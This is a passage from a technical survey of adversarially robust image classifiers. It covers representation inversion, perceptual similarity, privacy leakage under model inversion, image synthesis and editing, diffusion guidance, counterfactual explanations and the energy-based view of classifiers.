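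Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested this by representation inversion, the procedure with which Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt their training images. Gradient descent changes a source image x₁ by δ until its representation R matches that of a target image x₂ as closely as possible:

$$\min_\delta \|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

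The objective contains no information about what real images look like. Engstrom and colleagues applied it to a standard ResNet-50 and to one trained adversarially with ℓ2-bounded perturbations. They mostly used the nine-group version of ImageNet, and results on the full set were nearly identical. With the standard model, the resulting image usually still looked like the source, even though its representation almost matched the target's. With the robust model, the image resembled the target, whatever the source.

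### Why a standard model gives a false match

A ResNet-50 reduces 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 numbers, so almost any representation is shared by a vast number of images. When gradient descent is used to search for an image with a given representation, it tends to find one near its starting point, because it changes the pixels mainly in the directions to which the representation is most sensitive. In a standard model, these include many directions in which people cannot see the change.

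The linear example from the previous section shows this in two dimensions. We can treat the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ as a representation with one number, and take the point (−1, 0) as the source and (1, 0) as the target. With the weights (1, 3), the source has the value −1 and the target 1. Gradient descent moves from the source along the weight vector and stops at (−0.8, 0.6), which has the target's value but is only 0.63 away from the source. With the robust weights (1, 0), it moves a distance of 2 and reaches the target itself.

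Engstrom and colleagues measured the same difference in their networks by limiting the ℓ2 length of δ. A small δ brought the source image's representation close to the target's in the standard model, but the robust model required a δ much larger than the ε used in training. Adversarial training penalises only changes within ε, so it does not directly impose this stability at larger distances. Even under tight limits, when the match was poor, visible features of the target appeared in the image.

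Inversion of the robust model also worked when it started from random noise, and when the image to be recovered was a photograph of a class missing from the training data or a structured random pattern. It therefore does not depend on features that serve only the nine trained classes. Engstrom and colleagues also blended pairs of images by taking weighted averages of their representations and inverting the results. The blends changed plausibly from one image to the other, without the double-exposure effect that averaging pixels produces.

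Most of this evidence consists of example pictures. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, added a numerical check using two other kinds of encoder, CLIP and DINO. CLIP pairs an image network with a text network, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. DINO is an image encoder trained without labels. They reconstructed 100 photographs from nearly uniform grey images by matching one encoder's vectors, then used the other encoders to measure the cosine similarity between each reconstruction and its original. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

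Reconstructions from standard CLIP scored 0.99 with CLIP itself but only 0.07 with standard DINO. Reconstructions from two robust versions of CLIP scored 0.43 and 0.49 with standard DINO. Reconstructions from standard DINO scored 0.26 with standard CLIP, and those from robust DINO scored 0.52. Reconstructions from robust models therefore contain much more that an unrelated network can detect, though they are still far from copies. Runs from different random starts differed mostly in small shifts and horizontal flips.

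### Visualising and editing single features

A related procedure maximises one coordinate of the representation to find out what that coordinate responds to. In standard models, the result tends to look meaningless or like the starting image. Researchers usually add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures, but then it is hard to tell which parts of the result come from the network and which from the constraints.

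Engstrom and colleagues needed no such constraints for the robust model. Maximising a given coordinate produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images, including noise. The test photographs with the highest values of that coordinate also showed the pattern, so it was not just an artefact of the optimisation.

The same procedure can edit an image if it stops early enough to preserve the original content. Engstrom and colleagues added features such as stripes or red limbs to photographs this way, stopping as soon as the chosen coordinate exceeded all the others. They used random coordinates as well as hand-picked ones, which reduces the risk of selective examples, but they judged the results by eye.

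### Training a decoder

Whether gradient descent can recover an image from its representation depends on how much information the representation contains and whether the network's gradients help find the image. A standard representation could contain as much information about the image as a robust one but have gradients that don't help recover it. A separately trained decoder can distinguish missing information from unhelpful gradients.

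Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, froze a classifier and trained a generator to turn its features back into images. They used the same generator architecture for standard and robust features, the classifier's own in reverse with no extra layers, so that any gain would come from the features and not from a more powerful generator.

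They used up to three losses. The pixel loss compares the reconstruction with the original pixel by pixel, and the feature loss compares their features in the frozen classifier. The adversarial loss comes from a second network that learns to distinguish reconstructions from real images, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN). They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of pixel error in decibels; SSIM, which compares local structure; and LPIPS. Better reconstructions have higher PSNR and SSIM and lower LPIPS.

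| Classifier and losses | Features | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, pixel | Standard | 17.56 dB | 0.454 | 0.624 |
| AlexNet, pixel | Robust | 19.90 dB | 0.505 | 0.596 |
| AlexNet, pixel and feature | Standard | 14.46 dB | 0.103 | 0.713 |
| AlexNet, pixel and feature | Robust | 17.18 dB | 0.284 | 0.601 |
| AlexNet, all three | Standard | 15.06 dB | 0.307 | 0.547 |
| AlexNet, all three | Robust | 17.23 dB | 0.358 | 0.567 |
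| VGG-16, pixel and feature | Standard | 18.35 dB | 0.466 | 0.327 |
| VGG-16, pixel and feature | Robust | 21.06 dB | 0.538 | 0.225 |

Training with the pixel loss alone is the cleanest test because it never uses the classifier's gradients. Robust features still scored 2.3 dB higher, a reduction of about 40% in mean squared error. They therefore hold more information that a simple decoder can use, in addition to having better gradients. Scores vary by 2 to 3 dB between images, so this average gain may not hold for every image.

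Adding the feature loss lowered SSIM from 0.454 to 0.103 for standard features and from 0.505 to 0.284 for robust ones. The larger drop for standard features is consistent with a standard classifier giving matching features to images that look wrong. Robust features did worse than standard features on only one measure, LPIPS with all three losses.

The robust VGG-16 classifier labelled 48.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 65.0% for the standard one, but its features gave better reconstructions. The features came from an intermediate layer that still has a spatial layout, with 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 numbers, so they preserve far more detail than the penultimate layer that Engstrom and colleagues inverted. The AlexNet features had 9,216 numbers, which may be one reason VGG-16 gave better reconstructions than AlexNet.

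Rojas-Gomez and colleagues then used the robust encoder and its generator for style transfer, denoising and anomaly detection. For style transfer, they gave the features of a content image the same mean and covariance as those of a style image, decoded the result, and repeated this at two finer scales. For denoising, they added connections that carry fine detail past the narrowest layer, and trained the generator to recover clean images from the features of noisy ones. They report that robust features did better than standard ones in all three tasks. The trained generator also reconstructed images more accurately than the gradient descent used by Engstrom and colleagues.

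### Robust features as a measure of similarity

If images with similar robust representations look alike, the distance between representations should predict how similar people find two pictures. Researchers test similarity measures with the two-alternative forced-choice test, a method from psychology. Each trial has a reference image and two candidates, and people choose the candidate that is more like the reference. A measure is correct on a trial if it gives that candidate the higher similarity score, and random guessing would be correct on about 50% of trials.

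Croce and colleagues used two collections of such judgements, BAPPS and NIGHTS. BAPPS contains 64-by-64-pixel patches of photographs with various distortions. NIGHTS contains larger synthetic images that differ in properties such as pose, perspective, colour and the number of objects. They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors.

They fine-tuned existing CLIP image encoders on ImageNet for two epochs, under ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255. One method, TeCoA, is adversarial training with class labels, in which the score of a class is the similarity between the image's vector and the text vector of the class name. The other, FARE, uses no labels. It trains the new encoder φ to give an attacked image the vector that the original encoder gave the clean one:

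$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The table gives results on clean images for a vision transformer (ViT-B/32) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B). The last column is an average over 13 data sets.

| Encoder | Fine-tuning | BAPPS | NIGHTS | ImageNet classification | Other classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
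| ViT-B/32 | None | 69.1% | 85.1% | 66.1% | 70.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | FARE | 74.1% | 91.1% | 55.4% | 53.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | TeCoA | 74.1% | 91.0% | 58.3% | 46.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 68.2% | 87.2% | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | FARE | 74.0% | 90.6% | 62.6% | 60.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | TeCoA | 74.1% | 92.3% | 67.1% | 56.2% |

Agreement with human similarity judgements rose for every encoder tested, even though the fine-tuning used no such judgements. On BAPPS, the ViT-B/32 improved most on artificially coloured patches, where FARE raised agreement from 61.1% to 70.8%. The gain under FARE must come from the perturbations, because without them the original encoder already has a loss of zero and training would change nothing.

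The same fine-tuning made ordinary classification much worse. CLIP can classify images without training on the task (zero-shot classification) by choosing the class name whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector. On the 13 data sets other than ImageNet, the ViT-B/32's accuracy fell by 16.6 percentage points with FARE and 23.6 with TeCoA. The losses on ImageNet were smaller, probably because the fine-tuning used ImageNet images.

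The gain in similarity judgements is also limited. When Croce and colleagues trained the ViT-B/32 on human judgements from NIGHTS, most of the difference disappeared, with the standard encoder reaching 94.8% on that collection and the FARE encoder 95.3%. Robust encoders are better at judging how alike two versions of a scene look, but no better at judging whether two different pictures show the same kind of thing. On THINGS, where the task is to find the odd one out among three objects of different categories, ConvNeXt-B scored 50.7% before fine-tuning, 51.2% after FARE and 48.1% after TeCoA. In a search for other photographs of the same Paris landmark, mean average precision (a score for ranking the right images first) fell from 74.6% to 64.1% with FARE.

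Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features with no meaning to people, but they leave the full explanation open. Their suggestion would explain the BAPPS result in particular, since a fragile feature can change greatly under a distortion that people hardly notice.

### What else a robust model accepts

The forced-choice test uses photographs and images close to them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, from March 2026, concerns every possible image, including noise. A network's perceptual manifold for a class c, defined in the previous section, here has a confidence threshold of 90%:

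$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

To sample from this set, the researchers start with random noise and raise the probability of the class by gradient ascent until it passes 90%. They measure how widely the samples spread by the participation ratio, which they compute from the eigenvalues λ of the samples' covariance matrix:

$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction, and equals the number of pixel values, D, if they vary equally in every direction. It is about 10 for photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for a standard network's perceptual manifolds. The volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension, so the paper calls this gap exponential misalignment.

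Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but only slowly at first. A network with 43.21% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 still had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. The most robust networks averaged about 250, 12 times lower than the ratio for the standard network but 25 times higher than that for photographs. The main directions in which the samples varied were hardly closer to those of photographs than expected by chance. Even for robust networks, most samples looked like noise. Recognisable ones appeared only in a few classes with unusually low ratios, such as deer (80), dogs (133) and horses (140) in a network with 71.07% robust accuracy.

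These figures probably overstate the gap between networks and people. The comparison is with real photographs, but people would also recognise a deer in a drawing or a noisy picture, and the set of all such images is much larger. The figures also use "dimension" loosely. Strictly, the set of images above the 90% threshold has full dimension for every network, because a network's output changes continuously with the pixels, so any image in the set can change slightly in all 3,072 directions and stay above the threshold. The participation ratio instead describes the samples that the search finds, which start as noise that varies in every direction. A standard network needs only tiny changes to become confident, so its samples keep almost all of that variation.

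This work's criticism of robust models is compatible with their good results as similarity measures. The forced-choice test only requires a model to rank two plausible-looking images, which it can do well even while classifying noise as a deer. The networks also differ, since the misalignment experiments on CLIP used a standard encoder. Its ratio exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528 both for real descriptions and for a string of random letters, but the experiments do not show how far adversarial fine-tuning would reduce it.

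A closer conflict is with representation inversion, where gradient ascent on robust models produces recognisable pictures even from noise. The difference is probably due to the objective. Inversion must match hundreds or thousands of numbers that describe one particular image, but a sample from the perceptual manifold must satisfy only one condition, and the search stops as soon as it does. Any noise that doesn't affect the class probability stays in the picture. Together, the results suggest that a robust representation constrains an image's appearance fairly tightly, while a confident classification constrains it very little.

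### What invertible features reveal about training data

Features that are easier to turn back into images may also reveal more about the images used in training. Croce and colleagues found that robust CLIP encoders yield recognisable paintings and public figures from a text description alone, while standard encoders yield mostly noise. This would be a risk for a network trained on private photographs, such as a face-recognition system.

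Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, measured how much networks trained to recognise people leak about their training data. An attacker with full access to such a network tries to reconstruct the face of each person in the training data. A separate classifier, the evaluator, is then applied to the reconstructions, and the share it identifies correctly is the measure of leakage. Earlier work used a standard evaluator, and Smith and colleagues also scored the same reconstructions with an adversarially trained one. The figures below are for FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs.

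| Network under attack | Clean accuracy | Identified by standard evaluator | Identified by robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.3% | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Adversarially trained, smaller ε | 92.8% | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Adversarially trained, larger ε | 89.1% | 43.0% | 90.1% |
| Trained towards non-robust features | 94.1% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

Adversarial training halves or doubles the measured leakage, depending on the evaluator. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as ground truth. A standard evaluator may miss visible facial structure and may identify people from patterns that humans can't see. A robust evaluator may favour reconstructions from networks that use the same features as it does.

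A third measure of leakage is the distance between reconstructions and private photographs according to another face-recognition network, where a lower value means more leakage. By this measure, the network that leaked most depended on the attack. Under the basic attack, it was the network trained with the smaller ε, at 0.758, compared with 0.806 for the standard network and 0.849 for the larger ε. Under the strongest attacks tried, it was the standard network, at 0.712, compared with 0.758 for the smaller ε and 0.829 for the larger.

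Better evidence for a general link across many kinds of network comes from Smith and colleagues, who fitted a formula that predicts leakage from clean and robust accuracy, using an undefended network and three privacy defences. They then applied it to other defences and training methods. With stronger attacks and the robust evaluator, the formula explained much of the variation in leakage (a pseudo-R² of 0.740, where 1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.598 under the usual evaluation. The link is a correlation, and its strength again depends partly on the evaluator.

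The network trained towards non-robust features is the clearest case, because both evaluators agree on it. It leaked almost nothing recognisable and lost only 0.2 percentage points of clean accuracy, so a network can recognise faces accurately with features that are very hard to turn back into a face. Smith and colleagues do not offer it as a practical defence, since it deliberately gives up robustness.

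## Generating and editing images with a robust classifier

Representation inversion recovers a chosen image. To make a new image, one can pick a class and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the classifier's score for that class. With a standard classifier, the score rises quickly but the picture hardly changes. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found that the same procedure works as a simple image generator when the classifier is robust. With a different starting image or loss, it can also edit photographs.

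Each classifier was a ResNet-50 trained with the default settings for its data set, under ℓ2 attacks with ε = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 3 for ImageNet. The method used no separate generator network and no added constraints to favour natural-looking pictures. The ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate.

### From a class label to an image

Gradient steps from a fixed starting image always lead to the same result, so variety has to come from the starting image, or seed. The algorithm has four steps:

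1. Choose a class y.
2. Draw a random seed x₀ from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training images of that class.
3. Take a gradient step on the pixels that lowers the loss for the label y, which raises the class score.
4. If the image is now further than ε from the seed in ℓ2 distance, move it back to that limit. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, the algorithm looks for

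$$x=\arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x',y),\qquad x_0\sim N(\mu_y,\Sigma_y)$$

A seed is the average image of the class plus a random mixture of the ways individual training images differ from that average. It therefore has colours and a rough layout typical of the class, but no distinct object. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, Santurkar and colleagues fitted the distribution to copies shrunk by a factor of four, then enlarged the seeds.

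On ImageNet, the algorithm took 60 steps of length 1 and could move up to 40 from the seed, about 13 times the bound used in training. On CIFAR-10, it took 60 steps of length 0.5, so it could never exceed the limit of 30. Like inversion, generation relies on stability well beyond the training bound.

The misalignment experiments in the previous section also used gradient ascent on robust models to raise a class probability, but mostly ended with noise. The samples here probably look better because the seeds contain no fine-grained noise that could remain in the picture, and because the steps continue for a fixed number of rounds instead of stopping at 90% confidence.

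### Why the two quality scores disagree

Santurkar and colleagues compared the Inception Score (IS) of their samples with the scores of two GANs, WGAN-GP and the then state-of-the-art BigGAN.

| Data set | Real training images | BigGAN | WGAN-GP | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 9.22 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | 331.9 | 233.1 | 11.6 | 259.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier beat BigGAN on IS but had a much worse FID (36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4). The comparison is inexact because BigGAN's images were 256 pixels wide and its IS depends on resolution (it was 166.5 at 128 pixels). But this small difference in resolution is unlikely to explain such a large gap in FID.

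The formula for IS suggests why an image optimised for a classifier's confidence does well on it:

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

Here p(y | x) is the set of class probabilities that Inception gives to one image, p(y) is their average over all generated images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. With 1,000 classes, the highest possible score is 1,000, which requires Inception to be certain about every image and all classes to be equally common. Santurkar and colleagues generated the same number of images for each class, which nearly meets the requirement for equally common classes. They also optimised each image to make a robust classifier confident, which is likely to make Inception confident too because adversarial perturbations often transfer between networks.

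IS does not measure variety within a class. A generator that repeated one convincing image per class 50 times could still get the maximum score. FID would penalise it heavily, because the features of its images would vary far less than those of real ones. Any texture or background left over from the blurred seeds also worsens the samples' FID. GANs have an advantage on FID because their adversarial loss directly rewards likeness to real images.

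Santurkar and colleagues offer two explanations for the Inception Score (IS) results, the transfer of adversarial examples and the GANs' training objective, but did not test either. Transfer does not guarantee a high IS, since both GANs scored higher than the robust classifier on CIFAR-10.

The choice of seeds also limits diversity. A normal distribution has a single centre, so it is a poor fit for a class with several typical appearances, such as close-up faces of dogs and whole dogs on grass. Santurkar and colleagues suggest using several normal distributions per class. The next section describes methods that train a robust classifier to generate images as well as classify them.

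### Editing by changing the start point or the loss

The same gradient steps can edit an existing picture if they begin from that picture and something holds part of it in place. Santurkar and colleagues demonstrated five such tasks:

| Task | Starting image | What the steps raise | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | Photograph with a missing patch | Score of its true class | Penalty on changes outside the patch |
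| Image translation | Photograph from one group, such as horses | Score of the other group, such as zebras | Distance limit |
| Super-resolution | Enlarged copy of a small image | Score of its true class | Small distance limit |
| Sketch to image | Hand-drawn sketch | Score of a chosen class | Distance limit |
| Feature painting | Any photograph | One coordinate of the representation | Penalty on changes outside a selected region |

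For inpainting, they replaced a random square 60 pixels wide with the image's average colour and then minimised

$$L(x',y)+\lambda\,\big\|(x-x')\odot(1-m)\big\|_2$$

The mask m is 1 inside the missing square and 0 elsewhere, so the penalty applies only to the intact pixels. The method needs the true label, but the classifier can usually predict it from the damaged picture. When the result differed from the original, it often still looked plausible, because the class score only requires features of the right class, not the original ones. In other cases, the filled region was plainly wrong.

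Image translation uses a robust classifier trained only to separate the two groups, so it does not need matched pairs, such as a horse and a zebra in the same pose. But the result depends on what the classifier has learned. An ℓ∞-robust classifier for horses and zebras appeared to associate horses with blue sky, so the translation from zebra to horse failed. Robustness does not prevent a classifier from relying on the background, because a blue sky also survives small perturbations. Santurkar and colleagues expect larger and harder data sets to reduce this problem, since separating many classes requires more detailed features.

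Super-resolution is the only editing task with a reported measurement. Photographs were shrunk eightfold, then enlarged again using the robust classifier, with a PSNR of 21.53 dB. Bicubic interpolation, a standard method that blends neighbouring pixels, gave 21.30 dB, so the classifier reduced the mean squared error by only about 5%. Its results looked sharper in the parts of the image that matter for the class, but blocky elsewhere, because the starting image had been enlarged by repeating each pixel.

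The evidence for the other tasks consists of pictures. Santurkar and colleagues drew most of their examples at random from the test set, which makes the examples more informative than hand-picked ones.

### Weaker robustness for mask-guided editing

Editing an image while keeping its fine detail may require less robustness than generating one from a seed. In *MAGIC*, Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues (2023) used a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 bound of only 0.05, a sixtieth of the bound that Santurkar and colleagues used on ImageNet. They call this model quasi-robust because it would not withstand a serious attack.

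One method takes an image, a mask that marks an object in it, and a second mask with the desired position or shape. It starts from random noise and combines gradients from three networks. The classifier supplies features of the object's class. A small network, trained to predict the mask from the original image, pushes the object to match the second mask. A third network compares small patches with those of the original to keep the texture similar.

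Rouhsedaghat and colleagues give two reasons for the low bound. First, the method uses the classifier's own prediction as the target class, so the classifier needs high clean accuracy. Second, the gradients of strongly robust models follow coarse edges and miss fine ones. When they varied ε in an earlier editing method, a standard classifier produced fragmented objects, weakly robust ones produced whole objects, and strongly robust ones produced blurred objects with missing details. They compared the images by eye and did not search for the best ε.

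The FID results support using the quasi-robust classifier for objects but not for scenes. Substituting it for the standard classifier in the earlier method lowered FID from 75.90 to 60.99 for objects but raised it from 79.14 to 82.11 for scenes. The complete method reached 30.79 and 41.36, so the other two networks accounted for much of its improvement.

### Guiding a diffusion model

A robust classifier can also supply only the class information and leave realism to a dedicated generative model. At step t of a diffusion model's denoising, the image is a mixture of a clean image x₀ and random noise z, with α_t rising from 0 to 1 as the noise disappears:

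$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,z$$

At each step, the model estimates the score of the distribution of noisy images, ∇ log p(x_t). Classifier guidance adds the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for the desired class y:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

For s = 1, Bayes' rule makes this the score of images of class y. A larger s pushes the images further towards those the classifier scores as typical of y, which improves their quality but reduces their variety (see the textbook *Generative Models*, 2026). Dhariwal and Nichol used this method in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) to reach an FID of 2.97 on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels.

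The classifier has to work on noisy images, so it needs separate training on them. *GradCheck* (2024) interprets this training as a special type of adversarial training, because it makes the classifier robust to the added noise. Kaur and colleagues' results with randomized smoothing also suggest that such a classifier already has somewhat aligned gradients.

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) argued in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* that training the classifier on noisy images is not enough. One of their reasons is that, as described earlier, the gradients of class scores can change while the loss stays the same. This is not a problem for guidance, because guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability, which does not change.

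Their other reasons are better. Standard training rewards correct labels without steering the gradient towards visible features of the class. Following that gradient for many steps may also resemble an adversarial attack on Inception, so FID could improve without the images looking any better.

An existing robust classifier would not work as a guide, because it has never seen heavily noisy images. Kawar and colleagues therefore trained a new one that takes the noise level t as a second input. Each training step had four parts:

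1. Take a training image, choose t at random and add the corresponding amount of noise.
2. Attack the noisy image with up to seven PGD steps, within an ℓ2 bound of 0.5.
3. Stop the attack as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label.
4. Update the weights on the attacked image, with its original label and t.

Stopping the attack early matters because a full attack on an already noisy image can overwhelm the classifier at the start of training. At first, the classifier gets many images wrong even without an attack, so it trains on those images with no attack applied. The attacks grow stronger as the classifier improves.

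They used this classifier to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model, which already takes the class label as an input, and generated 50,000 images. The table also gives precision, the share of generated images that fall among the real ones in a feature space, and recall, the share of real images that fall among the generated ones. For each classifier, they used the value of s that worked best.

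| Guidance | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Standard classifier, s = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Robust classifier, s = 1 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

Guidance accounts for most of the improvement in FID, and robustness adds only 0.12. The lower recall comes from the larger s. At equal values of s, the robust classifier did at least as well on both precision and recall. At s = 1, for example, its precision was 0.82 and its recall 0.56, against 0.80 and 0.53 for the standard classifier.

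On CIFAR-10, the difference was even smaller. The best FID was 7.58 with the robust classifier, 7.62 with the standard one and 7.67 without guidance. The gain may be small because the standard classifier is already partly robust from training on noisy images.

The survey that Kawar and colleagues ran is an important check on FID, which may itself be open to adversarial effects. People showed a real but moderate preference for images made with the robust classifier. They saw 200 pairs of images, each made with the same class and random seed but different classifiers, and chose the image they found more realistic and closer to the class name. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the standard one, and the rest expressed no preference. Among people who expressed a preference, the majority favoured the robust classifier in 61.5% of the pairs and the standard one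 in 31.5%. When the standard classifier produced the better image, the difference was mostly in lighting, colour saturation or focus.

### Guidance without a classifier

By then, a simpler method had appeared. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), Ho and Salimans train a single diffusion model to predict the noise both with a class label and without one, and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions:

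$$\hat\epsilon(x_t,y)=\epsilon(x_t)+s\,\big(\epsilon(x_t,y)-\epsilon(x_t)\big)$$

The difference in brackets is the diffusion model's own estimate of the gradient of log p(y | x_t), up to a factor that depends on the noise level. The model can therefore guide sampling without a separately trained classifier. This method achieved a trade-off between FID and IS similar to that of classifier guidance.

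Classifier-free guidance took away much of the practical value of a better guiding classifier. It also accepts conditions other than class labels, including text, and *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) notes that many models rely on it. An improvement of 0.12 in FID is a weak reason to train an extra network adversarially when the usual method needs no classifier.

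Guiding classifiers are still useful when the condition is new. As *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) points out, classifier-free guidance needs a diffusion model trained with the condition, so a new kind of condition means retraining the model. Kawar and colleagues similarly argue that a separate classifier can add classes later or combine several in one image. Their experiments do not test this advantage, because their diffusion model and classifier used the same 1,000 classes.

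Even in this role, there are alternatives to adversarial training. *GradCheck* reports that stabilising the gradients during sampling considerably improves the images obtained with non-robust classifiers.

### Counterfactual explanations

A guiding classifier is also needed when the purpose of an image is to explain that classifier's decision. A visual counterfactual explanation is the smallest meaningful change to an image that would lead a classifier to a different decision. For a photograph that a classifier labels "cat", it might be the same animal with the ears and muzzle of a dog. The usual formula, by Wachter and colleagues (2017), balances closeness to the original image x* against the loss for the desired class y′:

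$$\min_x\; r(x^*,x)+\lambda\,\ell(f(x),y')$$

An adversarial example solves the same problem. If r measures distance in pixels and f is a standard classifier, the smallest change that solves it is invisible, and people learn nothing about cats or dogs from it.

One remedy is to search only among an image generator's outputs by changing its latent code, the short list of numbers from which it builds a picture. But *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, from January 2026, argues that this is not sufficient, because a powerful generator can also produce realistic images with small changes that fool the classifier. The paper proposes measuring distance in the feature space of a robust model, while the classifier being explained remains a standard one.

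The method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), looks for a whole path of images from the original to the counterfactual. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points on a curved surface. The path consists of latent codes z₀ to z_T, which the generator g turns into images, and its cost is

$$E=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k\frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\big\|h_k(g(z_{i+1}))-h_k(g(z_i))\big\|_2^2$$

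Here h_k gives the activations of layer k in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, w_k corrects for the size of the layer, and δt = 1/T. Because the cost squares each change, ten equal steps have a tenth of the cost of one jump of the same total length. Low-cost paths therefore change gradually in the robust model's features.

The search has two phases. In the first, the path runs from the original image to an arbitrary real image of the target class, and gradient descent adjusts only the images in between. In the second, the endpoint can move too, and the objective adds the classification loss with a weight that grows over time. At regular intervals, the endpoint moves to the image on the path that is closest to the original among those the classifier already assigns to the target class, which pulls the counterfactual towards the original.

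The paper tests PCG on photographs of animals, faces and plant leaves. One comparison on the animal photographs includes plain gradient descent on the classification loss in the generator's latent space, with both a standard and a robust classifier. In the table, FID compares the counterfactuals with real images of the target class, and robust FID makes the same comparison using an adversarially trained network instead of Inception. LPIPS measures how much each counterfactual differs from its original image. Lower is better in every column.

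| Method | Classifier to explain | FID | Robust FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Standard | 25.4 | 39.7 | 0.89 |
| Gradient descent | Robust | 13.2 | 16.6 | 0.41 |
| PCG | Standard | 8.5 | 9.4 | 0.23 |

With plain gradient descent, a robust classifier halves both the FID and the LPIPS distance, which is direct evidence that its gradients lead to more realistic and smaller changes. But this doesn't explain how a standard classifier behaves.

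In a separate comparison, the best competing method measured distance with the standard classifier's own features. It changed the classifier's decision about as often as PCG (94% against 95%), but its FID was worse (12.7 against 8.3), as was its robust FID (28.3 against 9.1). The robust scores may be biased towards PCG, which also relies on a robust network, though not the one used in the evaluation. PCG's lead on the standard scores is therefore better evidence.

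These numbers do not isolate the contribution of the robust features. PCG also differs from its competitors in optimising a whole path and in starting from a real image of the target class, which could by itself make the results more realistic. The choice of that image seems to matter little. With 15 different starting dogs for each cat, the average LPIPS distance between the resulting counterfactuals was 0.21 times that between random pairs of dogs. The direct comparison of robust and standard features is visual. Interpolating between two images with the features of a standard ResNet-50 produced fading and sudden changes of class, which did not occur with robust features.

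PCG takes 3.4 minutes per image on an H100 GPU, compared with 1.6 minutes for plain gradient descent. It also needs a good generator for the relevant type of image and a robust network trained on similar images, because the network is robust only near its training data.

A more basic limitation is that PCG's counterfactuals don't show everything a standard classifier relies on. PCG avoids fragile changes by design, so it finds a visible change that would alter the classifier's decision, even if a much smaller, invisible one would do the same. This is useful for learning which visible features affect the decision, but it leaves out the non-robust features that standard training picks up.

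## From robust classifier to generative model

Gradient steps on a robust classifier's scores can produce recognisable images, although the loss used to train it contains nothing about what real images look like. To explain this, researchers treat the classifier as an energy-based model. Such a model gives each image x a number E(x), its energy, and lower energy means higher probability:

$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

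The constant Z is the sum of e^(−E) over every possible image, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z for a deep network, but it cancels in the ratio of two images' probabilities.

### The energy in a classifier's scores

Any classifier already defines an energy, as Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. If f(x)[y] is the score for class y, then

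$$E(x,y)=-f(x)[y]\qquad\qquad E(x)=-\log\sum_y e^{f(x)[y]}$$

The joint energy E(x, y) describes an image together with a label, and the marginal energy E(x) describes the image alone. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) gives the usual class probabilities, so this interpretation does not change how the network classifies.

Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the scores (2, 0, −1). Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 8.76, so the energy is −log 8.76, or about −2.17. The class probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Adding 3 to every score multiplies each exponential by about 20. The class probabilities stay the same, but the energy falls to −5.17, which makes the image about 20 times as probable under the model.

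The cross-entropy loss does not register this change, because it is the difference between the two energies:

$$L(x,y)=E(x,y)-E(x)$$

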